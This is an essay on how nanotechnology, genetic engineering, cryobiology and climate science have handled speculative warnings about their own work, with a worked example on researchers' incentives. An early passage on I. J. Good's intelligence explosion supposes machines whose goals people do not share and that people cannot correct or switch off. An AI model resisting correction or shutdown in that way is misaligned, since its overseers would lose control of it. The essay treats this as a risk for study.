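# How scientific fields distance themselves from speculative warnings about their own work: nanotechnology, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence

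## What it means for a field to disown a warning

Researchers sometimes warn that work in their own field could one day cause harm on a very large scale. Their colleagues may investigate the warning, argue against it, or treat it as outside the field's concern. The third response has occurred in nanotechnology, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence, and its causes are disputed.

Disowning a warning can mean excluding an acknowledged danger from discussion, or studying a different technology from the one said to cause it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the hazards of a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, recounts that David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled biological weapons off the agenda in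 his opening remarks, while describing the technique as "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". In 2003 a U.S. House of Representatives bill to fund nanotechnology, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was feasible. The law Congress passed that year, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead, though it kept self-replicating machines on the list for a separate study of responsible development.

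### Three technologies and the fears about them

Molecular manufacturing is the American engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for building objects by mechanically guiding molecules into place with atomic precision. Drexler presented it to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). A machine called an assembler would do the building. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, compares the assembler to an industrial robot that holds reactive molecules and so controls when and where each chemical reaction happens. The closest thing in nature is the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins.

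In some designs an assembler could also copy itself, and this is the source of the fear. If each machine makes one copy per round, a single machine becomes about a billion after thirty rounds. In a passage from the archives of the Foresight Institute, which he founded, Drexler warned that tough replicators could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as "gray goo". In 2004 Drexler published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need self-copying machines.

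Molecular self-assembly is ordinary chemistry in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, as soap molecules do in the film of a bubble. It doesn't involve an assembler, a machine that would put each molecule in place.

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) explained the worry about it in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*. To multiply the joined DNA, researchers put it into a bacterium such as *E. coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A gene from the laboratory might therefore spread through people, animals or plants with unpredictable effects. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, people feared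 that harmless microbes would become resistant to antibiotics, make dangerous toxins or cause cancer. These would be accidents, but somebody might also build such a microbe as a weapon. Synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms, later added other possibilities, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that known life uses).

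In artificial intelligence, the feared outcome is a machine that people can no longer control. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known version in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one, which could do the same, a process he called an intelligence explosion. If such machines pursued goals that people did not share, people might be unable to correct them or switch them off. By 2003 the idea was familiar enough that Congress listed "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" in the same nanotechnology law, among the concerns the programme had to consider.

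These risks are speculative, meaning that they are possible large harms from a technology that does not yet exist or has not yet done such harm, and are argued for mainly from theory. Berg and colleagues wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". "Speculative" describes the evidence and leaves open whether the danger is real. Fifty years later the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judged that the fears of monstrous new microbes had been greatly overstated. The fear of weapons had more basis, since according to Cobb the Soviet Union had started a programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA before the Asilomar conference met.

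### Boundary work

Philosophers have long tried to say what separates science from other kinds of thinking. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if evidence could, in principle, prove it false. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) examined how scientists themselves draw the line in practice, such as when a university plans its courses or an agency awards grants. They publicly describe selected characteristics of science in a way that excludes some other activity. Gieryn called this boundary work and found three purposes for it.

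In expansion, a field claims authority that another group holds. John Tyndall, a lecturer at the Royal Institution in London, wanted more public support for science in Victorian Britain and faced two rivals, the Church and the engineers. Against the Church, he presented science as a matter of observed and useful fact. The engineers' steam engines and telegraphs were more useful still, so against them he presented science as abstract and pure theory.

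Expulsion, which Gieryn calls "monopolization" in his 1983 article, removes rivals who already claim to belong to the field, using labels such as "pseudo", "deviant" and "amateur". Gieryn's example is phrenology, the doctrine that the bumps of the skull reveal a person's mental faculties. George Combe taught it in Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century as a science that anyone could check. The city's anatomists held that only trained people could judge such claims, and they kept him out.

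The remaining purpose is to protect autonomy, which scientists do by blaming harm on people outside science. In 1982 the Reagan administration feared that American research was strengthening the Soviet military and wanted tighter control over what scientists published. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that university research was basic and that the leaks came mostly from sources such as equipment sales and espionage. When discussing funding, the same panel reminded legislators that technology depends on basic research.

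A field can respond to a warning about its own work in any of these ways. In expulsion, the field excludes the person who gives the warning. In protection of autonomy, it leaves that person alone and treats the danger as a problem of armies, companies or careless users. In expansion, it claims the danger as its own technical subject, and outsiders lose their say in it. Expansion is easier to miss because the field appears to accept the warning. Gieryn thought that the same style was also used in disputes between disciplines and specialties within science, which matters here because many of the people who gave these warnings were scientists or engineers.

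### Disowning is different from refuting

A field disowns a warning when it decides that the subject, or the person raising it, belongs outside the field. It can do this without refuting the warning, which would require showing that some part of it is false, such as a step in the physics or an assumption about how fast a microbe spreads.

The opponents of phrenology both argued against it and shut it out of institutions. William Hamilton, a philosopher, objected that phrenology compared two quantities without an agreed scale for either. Combe could try to answer that objection, but he could not answer being denied the chair of Logic at Edinburgh University, lecture halls at the Edinburgh School of Arts, and a section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Meanwhile, some phrenological ideas passed into respectable psychology without him. Phrenology was wrong, but a field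 can disown a false claim as easily as a true one. At Asilomar, nobody refuted the concern about weapons. Baltimore called the issue "very serious" as he ruled it out of the discussion.

### Signs that a field is disowning a warning

Four kinds of conduct are visible from outside, and each also has innocent forms.

A field can disown a warning by redefining itself to exclude the subject of the warning. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that deciding what "nanotechnology" means, and whose research counts as such, has large consequences for funding and legislation. The debate can also shift to a different question. After Asilomar, the American debate moved from the genetic engineering of human beings to the accidental release of microbes, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States. Definitions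 also change because research changes, so a new definition is a sign of disowning mainly when it removes the contested subject and little else.

Exclusion from meetings, posts or funds is the easiest form of disowning to document. Combe's case is one example, and the treatment of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, is a harsher one. Luke Muehlhauser reports in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) that scientists who study the effects of cold on living tissue changed their societies' bylaws to bar cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. His source is a cryonicist, and he notes that the account may be biased. Programme committees also turn people away every year for lack of room or merit, so the test is whether they apply the same standard to everyone.

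Ridicule is a sign that a field is disowning a warning when scientists use it instead of an argument. Many scientists are rude about ideas they have also refuted, and those cases do not count.

Finally, a field can hand the subject to other experts. Three months after Asilomar, Baltimore (MIT Center for Cancer Research, 1975) asked the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency whether the treaty against biological weapons covered recombinant DNA. The agency was a sensible choice, but a field can also lose a subject through neglect, as medicine did with ethics. A 1972 survey cited by Open Philanthropy found that none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. Theologians and philosophers took up the subject, called themselves bioethicists, and went on to shape the law. A transfer amounts to disowning the warning if the new experts lack the knowledge or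 power to act on the danger.

### Three rival explanations

Fields may disown warnings to protect their funding and standing, since scientists depend on public money and trust, and a frightening story threatens both. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who said at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, that safety precautions would "inevitably reduce the number of grants available". Black added that people who believed in controlling cancer ought to accept some risk. His remarks suggest that scientists were thinking about the good their grants would do as well as the grants themselves.

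Honest technical disagreement is the simplest alternative explanation. Most specialists may think the danger is impossible, or too remote to be worth their time. Muehlhauser allows that doubts about feasibility may fully explain why molecular manufacturing attracted so little money and scientific interest.

Muehlhauser also suggests that the advocates provoked hostility. Drexler's early supporters wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the chemists whose help they needed. Chemists resented the attention, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. Muehlhauser is very unsure that any of this made a difference. Open Philanthropy, which was funding work on AI risk at the time, chose its cases partly because they resembled that young field, so it had a practical reason to look for mistakes that advocates could avoid.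 Journalists can add to the hostility. In 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed a debate between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley. Kaplan and Radin found that the media had actively recruited the two men and reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed camps.

The explanations can all be true of the same person. A chemist may sincerely doubt that assemblers could work, worry about next year's grant and find Drexler irritating. Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the Academy's panel of bad faith, because science is both pure and applied, and their interests only influenced which aspect they mentioned.

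Consistency is probably the best test of whether a field rejected a warning for technical reasons. A technical objection to a machine counts against its promised benefits as much as against its dangers. If a field's leaders call a machine impossible when someone describes it as a threat, and then promise much the same machine when they ask for funds, the technical explanation is doubtful. It is more credible if scientists in another country or discipline, with no money at stake, reach the same verdict, and if the critics say what evidence would change their minds and then do change them.

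Timing is weaker evidence of motive but easier to find. If scientists suddenly distance their field from a warning just before a budget vote, that suggests they are worried about funding, whereas doing so after a new experiment or calculation suggests their technical opinion has changed. But the dates can overlap, as they did in 2003, the year of both the Drexler–Smalley debate and the nanotechnology law.

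One way to test whether hostility played a part is to compare how the field responds when different people give the warning. If respected insiders later say much the same thing and the field takes them seriously, the earlier advocates' manner or lack of standing probably helped cause the rejection. Private letters and minutes help test all three explanations, because when people dismiss a danger in public but worry about it in private, their dismissal reflects more than scientific disagreement.

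### Timeline

- 1960: The mathematician Norbert Wiener warns in *Science* that machines may act too fast for people to correct them.
- 1965: I. J. Good publishes the intelligence explosion hypothesis.
- June 1971: Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephones Paul Berg to question a planned experiment with a tumour virus and *E. coli*.
- 26 July 1974: *Science* prints the letter from Berg and colleagues, which asks for a pause in some experiments.
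- 24–27 February 1975: The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA meets.
- 26 March 1975: The Biological Weapons Convention takes effect.
- July 1976: The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issues guidelines for recombinant DNA research.
- 1986: Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*.
- 2000: The US government sets up the National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate federal spending on the field.
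- 7 May 2003: The House passes its nanotechnology bill by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, a summary of the bill.
- December 2003: The nanotechnology act becomes law, with the study of molecular self-assembly.
- 2016: Researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- May 2023: Leading AI researchers and company heads sign a public statement that puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
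- December 2024: A group of biologists warns in *Science* against creating mirror life.

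## Why researchers have reason to silence such warnings

Legislators, donors and newspapers rarely distinguish one laboratory from another, so researchers in a field share a reputation and often a source of money. If one researcher's warning frightens funders, every laboratory stands to lose, including those whose work has nothing to do with the danger. A warning that helps prevent a disaster mostly protects outsiders, who will never pay the field for it.

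### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 laboratories share $1 billion of public money, or $1 million each. If open discussion of some danger carries a 10% chance that funders will become alarmed and cut the total by 30%, the expected cost to the field is 10% of $300 million, or $30 million.

The discussion also lowers the chance of an accident that would cost the world $100 billion. If that chance falls from 1% to 0.9%, the reduction is worth $100 million to society. Researchers are a small part of society, so the field receives only 1% of the benefit, or $1 million.

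| Expected effect of open discussion on | Cost | Benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | $30,000 | $1,000 | –$29,000 |
| The whole field | $30 million | $1 million | –$29 million |
| Society, including the field | $30 million | $100 million | +$70 million |

In the last row, the lost research money counts as a loss to society. If funders spent that money on equally good work elsewhere, society's gain would be closer to the full $100 million.

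The gap between the first two rows helps explain why researchers might silence others as well as keep quiet themselves. A laboratory head who speaks out expects to lose $29,000, which conviction or the fame of having given the warning could easily outweigh. The other 999 laboratories together expect to lose almost $29 million, and their heads get none of the fame. As a group, those heads have a much stronger reason to stop their colleague than the colleague has to stay silent. They are also able to do it, because they referee one another's papers, sit on grant committees and elect the officers of professional societies.

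Silence is also risky, because if an accident happens and the suppressed warning comes to light, the scandal might cost the field the full $1 billion. Silence saves the field $29 million, or 2.9% of that amount, so it is no longer worthwhile once it raises the chance of such a scandal by more than 2.9 percentage points. But the scandal would come later, perhaps decades later. A laboratory head who sees only an even chance of still being in the field by then will count half the loss, which doubles the threshold to 5.8 points. Fear of exposure is therefore weakest when the danger is most distant.

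Two of the assumptions may not hold. Alarm doesn't always reduce funding, and critics have long accused climate scientists of exaggerating to attract grants. But climate scientists mostly warn about other people's emissions, and a frightened government may well pay for more climate research. A warning about a field's own products is a reason to do less of the work, although it can also bring in money for safety studies.

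The example also assumes that researchers believe in the danger. If they think it impossible, they see no benefit in discussing it and will object with a clear conscience. Outsiders can't tell silence of this kind from silence meant to protect a reputation, so only what the researchers said to one another can show whether they were thinking about reputation.

### Cryonics and cryobiology

Some private statements of this kind survive from the long quarrel between cryonicists and cryobiologists, the scientists who study living tissue at low temperatures. Cryonicists were offering the dead a chance of revival, not warning of a disaster. The quarrel therefore bears only on the part of the example about reputation, which is whether scientists will exclude people because of what outsiders might think.

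*Cold War* (Darwin, 1991) tells the story from letters, minutes and private conversations. Mike Darwin was a leading cryonicist who describes himself as one of the "generals" in the conflict, so the documents he quotes are better evidence than his commentary. By his account, relations between cryobiologists and cryonicists began well. In 1968 Arthur Rowe, later president of the Society for Cryobiology, gave advice by telephone on how to freeze a body. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, accepted research money from the Cryonics Society of New York. But by about 1970, Karow and the other cryobiologists who advised cryonics groups were under pressure from colleagues to resign from those positions.

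In June 1981 a session chairman at the Society's annual meeting invited Darwin to show slides of a cryonics procedure. About fifteen people watched. A cryobiologist sympathetic to cryonics later told him that the presentation had frightened the Society's officers, and that people were asking "what if the press got wind of this". In September 1982 the members voted by a large majority for new bylaws that included a clause on cryonics.

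The Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995) confirm that the clause existed, but it was milder than many accounts suggest. By a two-thirds vote, the Board of Governors "may refuse membership to applicants, or suspend or expel members" who practise or promote freezing dead people "in the anticipation of their reanimation". Members facing expulsion were entitled to fourteen days' written notice and could petition the board. Because the board could choose not to exclude cryonicists, CASTAC's anthropology blog post *Cryonics in the Cradle of Technocivilization* goes too far in stating that the Society "explicitly denies membership" to them. The adoption date comes from Darwin's article, and an update to the article dates the clause's removal to December 2017. *Cryonics* (2018), a magazine published by cryonicists, also reported that the bylaws had changed.

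Peter Mazur, one of the Society's directors, gave the plainest statement of motive in a letter to its lawyer in about 1986. He feared that association with "body-freezers" would damage a legitimate science and therefore "the careers of those of us in the field of cryobiology", and that good members would leave. He also gave reasons unrelated to careers: he thought the cryonicists' approach had no scientific validity, and they charged their clients for it.

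Mazur evidently cared about publicity as well as scientific quality. He was not much concerned about members who privately sympathised with cryonics but otherwise behaved as ordinary cryobiologists. The people who gave him "the most problem" were publicly known cryonicists who submitted scientifically adequate work, because they also published what he considered pseudoscience.

In June 1985 the board had already voted, with ten in favour and one abstention, not to publish two abstracts by cryonicists because publication "would be detrimental to the Society". According to Darwin, the research was on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, and did not concern cryonics. Four years later James Southard, the Society's vice-president, agreed on television that the work had failed peer review. But the only reason given in the resolution Darwin quotes is the harm to the Society.

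Cryobiologists had other grounds for keeping their distance. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016) describes how the bodies of nine early customers of the Cryonics Society of California turned up in 1979, abandoned, thawed and decomposed, in a crypt at a cemetery in Chatsworth. Shoffstall, a sociologist, worked partly from Darwin's archive, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The discovery came three years before the vote on the bylaws, and any professional society might have wanted to avoid being associated with such a business. Some objections were moral. Harold Meryman, president of the Society when it changed the bylaws, had written in 1978 that he found the goal of freezing humans "deeply disturbing".

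Money seems to have mattered as well, though the evidence is weaker. Several early cryonicists told Darwin that they could have had the cryobiologists' support, or at least their silence, if cryonics had grown rich enough to pay for mainstream research. Instead, cryobiologists had to keep explaining to the public that they did not freeze corpses, and got little in return. Darwin also reports that in 1981 a supervisor threatened to dismiss a researcher over his private ties to cryonics, and warned him that he would never get another federal grant if the ties became public. Darwin doesn't name the researcher, so the story is hard to check.

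In 2018 the Society gave up its special power over people who practised cryonics by replacing the clause with a position statement, which Darwin's updated article reproduces. The Society kept its low opinion of the claim. Its statement describes storing a body in the hope of revival as "an act of speculation or hope, not science", though it leaves the choice to the individual.

### Muehlhauser's comparison with nanotechnology

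Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2017 report for Open Philanthropy, puts more of the blame on the advocates. He compared cryonics with molecular nanotechnology, the research programme around Drexler's assemblers, because both had grown unusually slowly. In both fields, he found, advocates promoted their ideas to the public before doing much technical work, then disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, and were then excluded. On this account the advocates provoked their exclusion, and more tactful ones might have avoided it.

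The first part of the sequence fits Darwin's account. Robert Ettinger's popular book *The Prospect of Immortality* appeared in 1964, before cryonicists had frozen anyone with much skill. Cryobiologists resented the publicity. In 1989 David Pegg, who worked on preserving organs, complained that the media ignored serious research in favour of "the macabre lunacy of the cadaver freezers".

The second part is harder to reconcile with Darwin's account. He writes that cryonicists answered criticism mildly from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s, then tried to open a dialogue, and became aggressive only by the mid-1980s. The Society had already changed its bylaws by then, so if he is right, much of the disparagement followed the exclusion. Darwin had reason to present his own side as patient, but Muehlhauser also relied on a cryonicist for his account of the exclusions.

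The two cases also overlap. According to CASTAC, Drexler met cryonicists through a group that promoted space colonies before he wrote *Engines of Creation*, and the book has a chapter on cryonics. Cryonicists relied on molecular engineering to repair freezing damage. When Darwin said so at the Society's 1985 meeting, a cryobiologist shouted that it was "pure science fiction". Chemists and cryobiologists were thus reacting in part to the same people and the same idea, so the comparison is weaker than one between two separate cases.

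It also lacks a contrasting case, such as a field whose advocates did the technical work first and were polite to researchers in neighbouring fields, but were excluded anyway. Without one, we can't tell how much the advocates' manner mattered. Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" about it, and described his findings as rough impressions that he formed more quickly than his account of bioethics.

### Restraint among climate scientists

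Scientists can also play down a danger without anyone voting to exclude them. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that climate scientists tend to make less alarming predictions than the evidence warrants, a habit it calls "erring on the side of least drama".

They reviewed earlier studies that compared projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, with what later happened. Between 2008 and 2011 they also interviewed scientists who studied the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

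In most of the comparisons, the projections were accurate or too low. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by an average of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures rose within the projected range, towards its upper end. One exception was the IPCC's first report, in 1990, which projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred.

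The interviews suggested why scientists might prefer estimates that are too low to ones that are too high. In January 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of chlorine monoxide, a sign of coming ozone loss, and in February they warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* accused people at the agency of wanting to create a panic for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Severe Arctic ozone loss did occur in the winter of 2010–11.

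The IPCC's 2007 report showed a similar caution about ice. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the available models could reproduce. The report projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, leaving out possible rapid changes in ice flow. Some individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. Several scientists who wrote the report told the interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible at the time, and Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be true.

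A low projection is weak evidence of self-censorship, because the model behind it may be incomplete. IPCC projections, for example, did not include the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, gave stronger evidence in an interview. He said that for many of the IPCC's scenarios the scientists' own best guesses were worse than the figures they published, which he attributed to a fear of crying wolf. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that each report had underplayed the more extreme possibilities. These are the recollections of two people, but they describe a gap between what scientists believed and what they published.

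Brysse and colleagues attribute the habit of understatement mainly to the values of science. Scientists admire restraint and ask for stronger evidence when a conclusion is dramatic, and attacks from outside make them more cautious still. They argue that American politics cannot be the whole cause because the IPCC draws on scientists from many countries. If this is correct, a field can understate a danger even when none of its members is thinking about grants. Climate scientists have less financial reason for silence than researchers whose own work creates the danger, so the habit may be stronger in fields where both money and professional values discourage warnings.

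The thesis rests on a small number of projections, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the studies they reviewed used much the same measurements. It is also hard to apply, because a reader who knows that scientists lean towards low estimates still cannot tell how far any particular estimate is too low. A reader who added a margin to all of them would exaggerate the dangers that scientists had judged correctly.

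### The case for excluding weak claims

Science depends on rejecting most bold claims. Referees have limited time, and a journal or conference that accepted everything would be useless to its readers. Speculative warnings are especially easy to produce, because nobody can yet run the experiment that would refute them.

The invented numbers can also support this case. Suppose that only one alarm in five is like the one in the example, and the other four concern nonexistent dangers. Discussing an alarm then brings society an average benefit of $20 million, at a cost of $30 million in lost research. Society would do better if the field ignored all five alarms than if it discussed them. Discussing every alarm is better only if more than three in ten are justified. Nobody knows the real proportion, and a researcher who has seen many scares come to nothing may reasonably think it is low.

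False alarms can also make it harder to act on true ones. After the Arctic ozone hole failed to appear in 1992, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter wrote that NASA might have helped the White House officials who wanted to wait before doing more about ozone.

A field's reputation also helps the public decide whom to trust. The legal study *Cryopreservation and current legal problems* finds that people who choose cryonics are very vulnerable, and that without proper regulation the companies can exploit the dying and the dead. If the Society for Cryobiology had welcomed cryonicists, they could have advertised their membership to customers who could not judge the science. This risk makes Mazur's concern about the fees easier to share, even though he raised it alongside one about careers.

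This defence works best when a field examines claims before it rejects them. In the example, society gains $70 million if the field discusses the one sound alarm and drops the other four, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to find out which alarm is sound. The field's own specialists are best qualified to do this, but they stand to lose if the alarm is sound, and outsiders with less at stake usually know less about the subject.

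The need for standards also doesn't justify rejecting adequate work because of who did it, as the Society's board appears to have done in 1985. Locksley McGann, a cryobiologist at that year's meeting, did not think cryonics could work. But Darwin recalls that McGann approached the cryonicists and told them that he believed they were sincere and that nobody, including the Society, had gained from the way his colleagues treated them.

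## How nanotechnology was redefined

Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing before he called it nanotechnology. In 1981, while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on how engineers might build with single molecules. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the rotary motor that turns a bacterium's tail. Drexler argued that once chemists could design proteins, they could make similar machines and use them to put other molecules in place.

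Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made the word "nanotechnology" widely known. A Japanese engineer, Norio Taniguchi, had coined it in 1974 for machining parts to extremely fine tolerances. Drexler used it to mean building objects with assemblers that followed an atomic plan. By this definition, a chemist who mixed two liquids and let their molecules collide at random was not doing nanotechnology, however small the product.

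### A definition by size

US government agencies arrived at a different meaning. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review that Congress ordered, traces the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) to informal talks among agencies in the mid-1990s, when scientists were getting better at measuring and handling very small structures. The agencies formed a working group in September 1998. In March 1999 its members proposed a budget of half a billion dollars, and in January 2000 the government formally established the initiative. Congress gave the NNI a basis in law in 2003, the year Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 report gives for its start.

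The NNI defines nanotechnology as work at lengths of about 1 to 100 nanometres that produces structures with new properties because of their size and involves control at the atomic scale. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Grouping research by size has a scientific basis, because a material can change colour, conduct electricity better or become more reactive when its pieces are small enough.

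| Definition | What counts as nanotechnology | Sunscreen with nanoparticles | Self-assembled film | Assembler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Building to an atomic plan with molecular machines | No | No | Yes |
| NNI | Work at about 1 to 100 nanometres that uses the new properties found there | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |
| 2003 Act | Work at the atomic, molecular and supramolecular levels, aimed at fundamentally new structures and functions | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

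A strict reading of the NNI's condition about atomic control would exclude a fine powder. But the U.S. House Committee on Science listed sunscreens that block ultraviolet light among the field's first products. Congress's definition in the 2003 Act has no length scale. It covers the ability to "manufacture at the atomic, molecular, and supramolecular levels", which is closer to Drexler's wording than the NNI's definition is.

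None of the official definitions excludes the assembler, but they cover so much other research that the assembler became a small and doubtful part of the field. The NNI's definition is weak evidence that the field was disowning Drexler's warning, because it did not specifically exclude the assembler.

The new definition let chemists and materials scientists describe their existing work as nanotechnology. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) reports that federal agencies had funded research at this scale for more than a decade before the initiative began. The NNI has no research fund of its own. Its budget is the sum of what each agency reports as nanotechnology, so the total depends partly on how agencies label their research. In the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026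 Budget* (2026), NASA's figures include projects from its science directorate that it had not reported in earlier years. The same document presents the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry as a success for nanotechnology. The prize was for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that chemists first made in the late 1980s, before the initiative existed.

### Bill Joy's essay

In April 2000, before Congress had voted on the initiative's first budget, *Wired* magazine published Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written much of an influential version of the Unix operating system, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because they can copy themselves. He quoted Drexler's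 warning about runaway replicators and wrote that he now thought the dangers were greater than Drexler had seemed to think.

Joy had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and knew about the dangers of nanotechnology, but physicists persuaded him that it might not work, or not soon, and he turned to other things. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical. Joy concluded that the breakthrough needed for assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". He expected molecular electronics to be so profitable that it would draw investment into every other kind of nanotechnology.

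Joy's account was awkward for the new programme because it connected Drexler's machines to the research that the programme's supporters wanted to fund. Otherwise, they could have told legislators that the two were unrelated. Joy argued that ordinary, lucrative work on electronics would help to bring assemblers about. But the connection was weak. A circuit made of molecules doesn't pick up other molecules or build anything with them, and nobody has built an assembler since.

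Joy proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous technologies, a step he called relinquishment. Enthusiasts for new technology objected strongly. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a philosopher's reply, accused him of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on the subject but praised his courage in setting out his fears.

In September 2000 the National Science Foundation, one of the main agencies in the initiative, held a workshop on the social implications of nanotechnology. The workshop's published proceedings included a reply to Joy. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who championed the initiative, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work. A 2002 review by the National Academy of Sciences, which the House committee later quoted, described public speculation about unintended consequences as "some of it informed, but a lot of it wildly uninformed".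 In 2005, according to the National Research Council, the president's science advisers asked for regulation based on scientific results "and not on perceived fears".

These responses show that the leaders noticed the alarm, but not that they acted to protect the budget. Funding rose from $255 million in fiscal year 1999 to $774 million in 2003, according to a U.S. Senate committee report. The same report named Joy, the novelist Michael Crichton and the Prince of Wales as people who had raised fears of "gray goo". It then mentioned "less sensational concerns" about toxic particles and warned that Europe and Asia had joined the race.

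### What Congress changed in 2003

By 2003 the initiative's supporters wanted a law to protect it. According to the bill before the U.S. Senate, future funding might be "tentative and subject to instability" without one. *Congress Greenlights Nanotechnology R&D Measure* (Carlson, 2003) reported that manufacturers also lobbied for the bill, arguing that Europe and Japan might overtake the United States.

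On 9 April 2003 the House Committee on Science heard four witnesses, including the president of Drexler's Foresight Institute. *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), testimony from that day, suggested that nanotechnology's effects on society might become "the most difficult issue facing policymakers over the coming decades".

On 1 May the committee amended its bill. David Wu of Oregon proposed a study of whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was feasible. Brad Sherman of California proposed a study of safety, and a requirement that research on social and ethical concerns cover "non-human intelligence". The committee accepted these proposals by voice vote but rejected another, from Sherman and a colleague, to reserve 5% of the money for social and ethical research. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reported these decisions in *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full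 House*.

The Senate committee's report on its own version describes a review of the whole programme every three years, but neither of the special studies. On 18 November the Senate passed a new text, which NIH describes as "preconferenced", meaning that negotiators had settled the two chambers' differences beforehand. The House accepted it two days later. The official history printed with the Act lists no conference report, the document in which negotiators normally explain their changes.

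| Subject | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
| Tasks of that study | Review the technology, the barriers and current research; seek a consensus on feasibility | None listed |
| If feasible | Estimate a date and recommend a research agenda | Nothing |
| Safety study | Within six years | In the first review, due by June 2005 |
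| Self-replicating machines and their release | Included | Included |
| "Distribution of molecular manufacturing development" | Included | Omitted |
| Advanced AI, in the clause on social concerns | "Nonhuman intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" |

Under the heading "Study on molecular manufacturing", the bill from the U.S. House of Representatives asked about the feasibility of "the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale". The negotiators kept this wording in section 5(b) of the Act but inserted "molecular self-assembly for" in front of it, changed the heading and deleted the four tasks. The phrase "molecular manufacturing" does not appear in the Act.

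The change made the study much less useful. Chemists already knew that self-assembly worked, so the only open question was how far the method could go. The columnist James Pethokoukis raised this with Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group that had backed the bill. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reproduces his reply. Modzelewski agreed that "we already know what the bill asks for is possible", but said the study could examine to what extent. He added that some aspects of molecular manufacturing might come up, but "knowing the parties influencing the study, I doubt it". His reason was that neither the "legitimate scientific community" nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

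That is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, since Modzelewski placed Drexler outside legitimate science without mentioning any fault in his chemistry. His statement is limited evidence of why the clause changed, because he was a lobbyist speaking for scientists and did not say that he or his group had written the new wording. He also did not mention money or public fear. Pethokoukis wrongly thought that somebody had replaced "replication" with "assembly". The House bill mentioned self-replicating machines only in its safety study, and that mention stayed in.

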